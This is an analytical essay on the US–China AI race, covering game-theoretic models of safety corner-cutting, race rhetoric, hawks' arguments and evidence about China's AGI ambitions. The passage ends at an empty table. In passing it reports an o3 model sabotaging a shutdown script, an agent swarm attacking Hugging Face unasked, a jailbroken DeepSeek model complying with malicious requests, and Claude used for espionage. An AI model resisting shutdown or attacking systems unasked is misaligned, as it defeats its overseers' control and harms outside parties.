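In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the stronger team has a lead, measured in units of capability, and would win if both took the same precautions. The weaker team has to decide whether to take fewer precautions to overtake it.

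1. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the runner-up lets it win, the AI works with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity).
2. To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − lead. It values its own success at 1, so its expected payoff is almost exactly s − lead.
3. The runner-up is indifferent when s − lead = s × (1 − enmity). This simplifies to s × enmity = lead, so s = lead ÷ enmity.

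If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. Taking fewer would only add risk, since the leader would win anyway. When the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety, so the formula is capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, including the cap, without the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.05 whether it loses (0.25 × 0.2) or wins (0.25 − 0.2), so it has no reason to cut safety further. Either halving the enmity to 0.4 or doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.5 and reduces the risk of disaster from 75% to 50%.

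The leader accepts these odds because it dislikes the alternative more. If it took every precaution, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.8. The leader would value that outcome at 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), less than the 0.25 it expects from winning recklessly. It would rather run a 75% risk of disaster itself than let its rival win with about a 20% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable.

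The formula can support a hawk's case for a wider lead or a critic's case for less enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by companies to share exceptional profits, which could make a rival's victory less unwelcome. A policy that widens the lead can also raise enmity. Export controls might widen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but convince Beijing that an American victory would be a calamity, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1. The safety level, which is the lead divided by enmity, would stay at 0.25. Doubling the original lead to 0.4 would still raise the safety level to 0.4, even with enmity at 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

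The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. If the United States leads, its safety level depends on how bad China thinks an American victory would be. Washington can influence that view through what it says it would do with the lead. The formula can't convert David Sacks's figure of six to nine months for the lead into a safety level, because the model measures a lead relative to the speed a team gains by dropping its precautions.

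### More teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually raises the risk, since the best two are likely to be closer in capability. They were surprised that giving teams more information usually raises it too. The percentages below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Risk of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
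|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities choose precautions for an average opponent, while a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut precautions heavily in that case, and they seldom win against many rivals. Full information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

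These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. The first AI built determines the whole outcome, and only the winner's precautions matter. Precautions also always slow a team down, whereas Arbel and Tokson think a safer and more reliable product could have an advantage in the market. For the United States and China, the least realistic assumption is probably that teams choose only once, because both governments can change course every year.

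### Models in which rivals can respond

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of several rounds in which disaster strikes only the developer that ignored safety, so a careful developer protects itself. This assumption is reasonable for a company ruined by its own faulty product, but not for a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model a disaster that would hit both sides. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as that firm advances further.

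When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing by both firms is not. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, much as in a stag hunt. In one example, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing at once. If the rival would pace itself too, the leader does better to slow down. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in a version of the model where the danger rises steadily with the leader's distance from safety, even very fast research does not rule out a race.

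Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. In the middle range of risk, firms that can hide new models may find it worthwhile to cheat, because they can build up a lead before their rival notices. Pacing then lasts only if new models become public soon enough. Armstrong's teams could use information only to see how close their rivals were, while firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch cheats. Since the United States and China can respond to each other, the 2026 result is probably the better guide to them, and it favours transparency. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the two countries. It also assumes that both players know the risk, and a government that wrongly believes the risk is low would have little reason to hold back.

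The older finding about the number of competitors has held up better. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This matters for the contest with China because each side has several companies. An agreement between the two governments would not by itself end the competition among each country's laboratories.

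### The dangers of race rhetoric

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI as a race. A real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The description can have similar effects even if it is wrong, because governments and companies act on what they believe. The paper acknowledges some basis for the rhetoric, noting that companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

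Their distinction makes two common arguments look incomplete. The competition may be harmful even if critics are right that AI has no finish line, and hawks who show that the race is real still have to show that calling it one does no harm. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the distinction and concludes that a race reduces precautions and cooperation whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also warns that the story of an AI arms race creates its own risks.

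Arbel and Tokson think race rhetoric can produce the security dilemma it claims to describe. Each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more, which seems to prove that the race was real. In a stag hunt, this could happen even between two governments that both prefer restraint. If each needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back before it does the same, and the rhetoric lowers that confidence from 60% to 40%, both will race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same rhetoric could raise enmity and so reduce the leader's safety level.

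It is hard to test how much race rhetoric contributes to corner-cutting, because a real rivalry would produce both. The best evidence would be a case in which the rhetoric came before the rivalry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the US–China race is such a case, and that it began as "a fiction" told almost only in the West. According to the quoted passage, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", so the claim depends on whether China is trying to win.

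## The argument that the United States must get there first

American supporters of racing seldom set out their whole case at once. Put together, it has six premises.

1. Very powerful AI may come soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.
3. China will get it first if the United States slows down.
4. A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
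5. Moving fast and denying China chips will keep the United States ahead.
6. The added danger of racing is smaller than the danger of losing.

If all six premises are true, the United States should build as fast as it can and hold China back. The first four are close to the assumptions that *Against racing to AGI* attributes to people who want to race. The fifth is about whether the policy would work, and the sixth about whether it would be worth the risk. Premise 3 depends mostly on what China is trying to build, and premise 6 on how dangerous the technology is.

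*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay, makes almost the entire case. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024, after he raised concerns about security. When the essay appeared that June, he was raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis, as Lawfare pointed out. A course page at Aalborg University later put the fund at over $1.5 billion.

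### How soon very powerful AI might come

Aschenbrenner argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

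These forecasts come from people who raise money on the expectation that AI will soon be very powerful. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the dated forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

The premise is only that such AI may come soon, though, and governments prepare for many things they consider unlikely. A late arrival would weaken premise 5 more than this one. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American and allied hold on the key inputs to AI will last another five to ten years. If superintelligence is twenty years away, China may have its own advanced chip industry by then, and a sprint today would be largely wasted.

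### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead could grow into one, starting when AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic once told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. It is too early to rule that out, but the top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

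The leader would then put billions of automated scientists to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress accelerates sharply.

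Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could neutralise them. He writes that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, which swarms of tiny drones would then sabotage, and that robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Superhuman hacking could also shut down an enemy's armed forces.

The nuclear step is the most demanding because even near-complete success is not enough. Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%. If they had been nuclear, three nuclear missiles would have got through. A threatened state would also take countermeasures before the defences were ready, such as building more missiles, hiding them better or keeping them on higher alert, none of which requires superintelligence. It might even attack first.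 Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, since a state that is falling behind would want to disable the leader's data centres while it still could. So widespread belief in premise 2 is dangerous even if the premise is false.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the leader would make decades of progress while its rival built submarines. But interceptors and drones have to be made in factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide from satellites.

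Theft is another difficulty. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, the most important of which could be explained in an hour's phone call. It could also steal the weights of a finished model. He concluded that the government had to lock the laboratories down. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, concludes instead that no advantage based on software will last. He cites reports that unauthorised people soon gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and tests in which a publicly available OpenAI model was as good at hacking as Mythos. Graylin also has ties to one side of the debate, having spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, so premise 2 depends partly on premise 5.

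Armed forces also adopt new models slowly. Graylin says the Pentagon's security certification can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A seven-month lead in developing models is of little use to a force that takes a year to adopt them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. But Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face shorter delays than American ones, and if he is right, the American lead in weapons is smaller than the lead in models suggests.

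Anthropic describes a continuing contest in which advantages accumulate, and does not claim that anyone can win conclusively. It rejects the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line. Its best evidence is from hacking. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used the same bugs to break into American systems. This advantage is serious but falls far short of world domination, because it lasts only until the other side has a similar model or has repaired its software.

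### Whose victory, and for whom it would be worse

Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that a rival with a decisive advantage would threaten American security and prosperity, whatever the rival's political system. This gives Americans a good reason to want to win, but a Chinese official can make the same argument about the United States, and it gives a Brazilian no reason to prefer either country. The second is that an American victory would be better for people everywhere because the United States is a democracy. *Against racing to AGI* examines the first claim because it assumes less.

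In support of the second claim, Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on human enforcers and that AI could replace them. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey one leader would never stage a coup, so a dictatorship could become permanent. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because he wants institutions that can notice and correct their mistakes. Kinzinger, in *We Can't Afford to Flinch*, worries that exported Chinese surveillance systems could strengthen dictators in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia.

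*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei fears a Chinese lead because China is autocratic and runs a surveillance state. But that is how Beijing treats its own citizens, and a government can oppress its people without wanting to rule other countries. Hawks respond by pointing to China's claim to Taiwan. They could also say that nobody has seen how the Communist Party would behave if no other state could resist it. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions.

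The objection that an American winner might abuse its power too is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner expects anyone with superintelligence to be tempted to crush opposition, and relies on the checks in the US Constitution to prevent this. Amodei is less confident. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that authoritarianism backed by AI "terrifies" him, but he named AI companies as the next danger, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also wanted absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda by democracies. He worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". How much better an American victory would be than a Chinese one therefore depends partly on laws that the United States has not yet written, and racing leaves less time to write them.

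Carelessness about safety is a separate reason to fear a Chinese victory. Anthropic says only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. American laboratories have also had failures. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, an incident that partly prompted Amodei's September essay.

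### The entente strategy

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies to turn a lead in AI into a lasting peace. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes it as a mix of threats and rewards. Democracies would secure the lead, deter autocracies with military AI, and offer them a share of the technology's benefits in return for not attacking. AI would then help people in autocracies get round censorship, until the Chinese themselves brought about democratic reforms. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

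Aschenbrenner proposed a similar bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take more precautions when the runner-up minds the leader's victory less. An American promise not to interfere might help if Beijing believed that an all-powerful America would keep it. Amodei's version of the argument probably has the opposite effect, because in it an American victory would end the Communist Party's rule. In January 2026 he still wanted to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

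Aschenbrenner's historical model is the American offer to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to build bombs. He calls this the only approach shown to work. Dodge and Hochberg treat Atoms for Peace, an early form of the same policy, as a warning.

Amodei has kept to the main idea of this argument. When DeepSeek's model alarmed investors in January 2025, he wrote that it made chip controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quotes in its interview with him. In June 2026 he again wrote of an alliance of democracies protected by supply chains and export controls. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

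### Speed and chips

Hawks do not agree on why premise 5 is true. Aschenbrenner called the export controls prescient but did not expect them to be enough. He estimated that Nvidia's chips gave two to three times as much performance for the money as Huawei's. He thought China could afford the difference, since making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. His priorities were to protect American secrets and build the big data centres in the United States.

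Anthropic now argues that China's greatest shortage is of chips. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power also lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods, so a lead in chips brings a lead in other parts of AI development. In May 2026 the company said that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it blocked chip smuggling, the renting of foreign data centres and distillation. Washington has since restricted the renting of foreign data centres. Anthropic would benefit directly from such measures because it competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in comments reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

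Graylin objects that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip export controls. He adds that the controls will reduce Washington's bargaining power by pushing China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that Chinese laboratories kept up by evading them.

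That reply could explain away almost any result, but the Institute for Progress has at least put numbers on it. In its calculation, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* sets out, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The remaining lead is close to the seven-month average that the research group Epoch has measured, though well above Graylin's figure.

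The calculation also suggests that speed and denial are separate policies. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. The laboratories can copy proven methods, buy training data later at a lower price and train on the outputs of American models, so China shares in what the leader gains by speeding up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If both estimates are roughly right, a government could deny China chips and regulate its own laboratories at the same time.

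### Hawks who do not rely on AGI

Many hawks make no claims about superintelligence. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposed the sale of H200 chips on economic and military grounds. It pointed out that China already has excellent models and researchers, plenty of data and more than twice as much electricity as the United States. America's one definite advantage was computing power. In mid-2025 it had 74% of the world's total, and China had 14%. With H200s, Chinese companies could train better models and rent out computing abroad in competition with American providers. Selling only to approved companies probably wouldn't keep the chips from the Chinese military, which draws on civilian industry.

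Dodge and Hochberg argue that American and Chinese aims for the world order are incompatible and that AI will increase each state's power to pursue its own. Their argument doesn't depend on AI more advanced than existing models. They cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the break-ins succeeded.

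This case is easier to accept because it doesn't need premises 1 and 2, but it justifies less. *Against racing to AGI* notes that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave nobody a decisive advantage, because the losers could catch up. Protecting a 74% share of the world's computing power may justify losing some exports, but it is hard to see how it could justify a serious risk of catastrophe.

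Dodge and Hochberg nevertheless conclude that going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way to stay ahead in military AI. Their article reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control who gets such models, but do not consider whether American developers should slow down.

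### A lead as time for safety

Some hawks want a lead because it would give the United States time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of only two months, the country would rush from human-level AI to superintelligence without daring to stop. A two-year lead would let it give up some of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months or moving much of its computing power to safety research. Anthropic likewise expects a close race to weaken both testing and regulation.

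In his September essay, Amodei explains what developers would do with the time. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

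A year or two is longer than the American lead, which ChinaTalk puts at about nine months, counting models that American laboratories have not yet released. If China kept going at full speed, a complete American stop would erase the lead in less than a year. But Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones, so they would probably slow down as well. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or automated AI research. Holding finished models back for longer tests might not shorten the lead at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait for them too. But it would do less for safety, since developers would keep building stronger models in the meantime.

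The company that has to slow down also needs a lead over its American competitors. If a laboratory is nine months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of another laboratory in California, it can delay its work by only a few weeks before the other laboratory catches up. Amodei's plan therefore asks companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which he says would be legally difficult without government support. The plan could also fail if China stole a model's weights, because China could then continue working with the model while its American owner paused.

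Even a secure leader must be willing to make sacrifices for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to do so. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In the same essay, he calls for laws with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. But he considers a pause undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his September plan also requires that no slowdown let China overtake the United States.

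China's response could determine how much time the leader has, and the first reactions were negative. Amodei's September essay also asked the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei does not speak for the government. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

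Premise 2 may be the biggest obstacle to using a lead for safety. If a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world, a government that gives up six months for safety risks losing what it raced to win. It can accept the delay if a few months matter much less, but then it also had less reason to race. A government that is ahead is most likely to use its lead for safety if it fears an accident more than losing the race, and if it has decided beforehand how large a lead is enough.

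## Whether China is running the same race

The claim that China will get very powerful AI first if the United States slows down is easiest to defend if China is already trying to build it. Both sides of the debate about China's aims usually start with three official documents: the 2017 AI plan, the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 and the five-year plan of March 2026.

### AGI in the national plans

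The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called for China's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the "primary" centre for AI innovation by 2030, according to the summary in the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. The core industry was to be worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council also wanted to use the socialist system to "concentrate resources to undertake major AI projects", in the translation in George Washington University's *China AI Strategy*. China's leaders clearly wanted to be ahead by a certain date, but these targets were for developing an industry rather than for building a machine that would decide the race.

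Whether the 2017 plan mentions AGI depends partly on translation. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case that Beijing wants AGI. It quotes a line that lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence" theory among the research topics. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual one for AGI, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", which could describe any AI that handles many kinds of task. Jamestown later says in the same article that national policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The plan is therefore poor evidence of a decision to build AGI.

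The AI+ initiative is mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council told the rest of the government to bring AI into science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown says the initiative created "AGI-linked targets", but the passages it quotes are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems. Local governments have taken the same approach. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan for 2026–2030 (2026) sets a target for more than 90% of potential users to have adopted new AI devices and agents by 2030.

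The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, goes a little further. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In Euclera's English translation, the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". This clause is half a sentence in a plan whose draft mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that "general-purpose" would again be the better translation, but *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial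 general intelligence". The clause is therefore hard to dismiss as an American misreading, although a promise to explore does not commit the government to a date or a budget.

A second, less noticeable reference appears among the plan's brain-science projects, one of which is to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", in Euclera's translation. "Build" is a firmer verb than the one in the first reference, but the item is one of many in a list that runs from nuclear fusion to polar exploration.

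The plan's strongest language covers the chips that run AI models, but not the models themselves. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the plan's "extraordinary measures" with China's bid to lead in AI. In the section on key technologies, the plan applies that phrase, which Euclera translates as "unconventional measures", to integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields.

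The plan's chapter on computing power and algorithms sets no goal of superintelligence. The White House says Xi accepted the phrase "super intelligence" in September, but the phrase means AI in general, so it isn't evidence that Beijing has a new goal. Official language did change during 2026, but only slightly.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long written about AI races, disputes the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, he calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He objects to this picture of China rather than to the idea that a lead could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as finding it plausible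 that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

Several specialists on Chinese policy hold views similar to his. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, much as it did six years ago. Chan, of Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to speed up many industries and services. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the five-year plan favours broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

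Spending supports this view. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan says Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The four big American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. The difference is also large for start-ups. Z.ai had raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These comparisons leave out ByteDance, Tencent and the Chinese state, so they don't give a national total, but the omitted spending would have to be very large to close a ninefold gap.

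A government in a hurry to build AGI could partly make up for this by pooling its country's chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working on one job, and China's are spread among competing companies. Beijing could order the companies to hand them to one or two laboratories. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so, and says that any serious state effort to build AGI on a large scale would require it.

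That may not remain true. In the five-year plan, the government promises a national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, as well as feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The stated purposes are ordinary ones, such as matching supply with demand and making computing cheaper for small businesses. But the platform would also make it easier to direct chips to a favoured laboratory later.

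Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever larger models would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. China has a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data, which suit a strategy of wide adoption. This explanation is convincing, but it also gives hawks an argument against selling China more chips. If a shortage of chips is what keeps China from racing to AGI, selling it more could change that. Chan attributes China's approach to both constraints and Beijing's priorities, and the two are hard to separate while the constraints remain.

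The journalist who wrote the Transformer article and the publication's editor have both co-written work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent confirmation of his argument. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation is concerned with catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic.

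### The evidence that China wants AGI

Chinese companies say openly that AGI is their goal. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bloomberg report that he had made AGI the company's primary objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have also said they want to build AGI. Such statements help a company attract researchers and investors, but that is equally true in California, and few people doubt that OpenAI intends to build AGI.

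Jamestown's best evidence comes from below the national level. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai followed with a programme covering five kinds of general AI. That month, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Jamestown concludes that the party regards adoption and AGI as two halves of one strategy, in which adoption brings growth and legitimacy while frontier research brings a capability that no foreign government can cut off.

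This is a fair correction to the view that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but it doesn't show that the government is in the race Americans describe. The Beijing institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and believes that AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, agrees. A state that follows their advice is pursuing AGI, but not on the path where an American lead of a few months would matter most. Jamestown also cites a good deal of evidence that would look the same if China weren't pursuing AGI. For example, when the industry ministry ordered factories to use large models in June 2025, it could simply have wanted to improve manufacturing.

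China's five-year plan makes "intelligentised" warfare a priority for the People's Liberation Army, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. That is good evidence of an arms race but not of a race to superintelligence, because an army can use drones that pick their own targets without anyone having built AGI.

China's semiconductor programme is its closest equivalent to a wartime effort. Even Chan, who denies that Beijing's goal is AGI, calls it "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 AI processors. SMIC and other factories hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips) to 100,000 a year within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built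 a prototype of the EUV machine that China can't buy, though commercial use is probably years away. China would need chips even if it wanted AI only for uses such as factories, hospitals and drones, so the programme is better evidence of its fear of depending on foreign suppliers than of how it will use the computing power.

### Plans, boasts and behaviour

Policy documents are weak evidence of what a government does or doesn't intend. Officials write them to give broad instructions to ministries and local governments, and would leave out anything secret. Leaders also exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about his missiles. A Chinese government could understate its ambitions to calm Washington, or overstate them to motivate provincial officials. It may not have a settled intention. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction,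 in which case the documents would omit it because officials don't take it seriously, rather than to keep it secret.

Behaviour is harder to fake than public statements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories publish their models and detailed technical reports, which would be odd if these were the plans for a decisive weapon. Beijing has also made Chinese companies get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas a government that expected the race to be decided within two years would surely take every chip it could get. Graylin notes that the approval requirement slows down China's own laboratories, and cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that not one H200 had been sold to China by the spring of 2026.

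A hawk can answer that Beijing expects a longer contest and is giving up some speed now to have its own supply later. That is reasonable, but the American argument for cutting corners on safety depends on a short race, not a rivalry over decades. Chinese companies' publication of their models is also ambiguous evidence, because it is mostly a commercial decision. Graylin says Alibaba publishes to win cloud customers and DeepSeek to attract researchers. Either company could stop, or the government could make them stop.

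The state's aims may also matter less than both sides assume. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before its model became famous in January 2025. If a Chinese company reached AGI by pursuing its own plans, China would have AGI without Beijing ever having decided to race, and Beijing could then take control of it. This is probably the best defence of the hawks' premise, but it requires Chinese companies to be close enough to the frontier to get there.

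### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They give models the same tests, take the score of the best Chinese model and look up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute both publish such estimates, but they compare different things.

| Estimated lag | Whose estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
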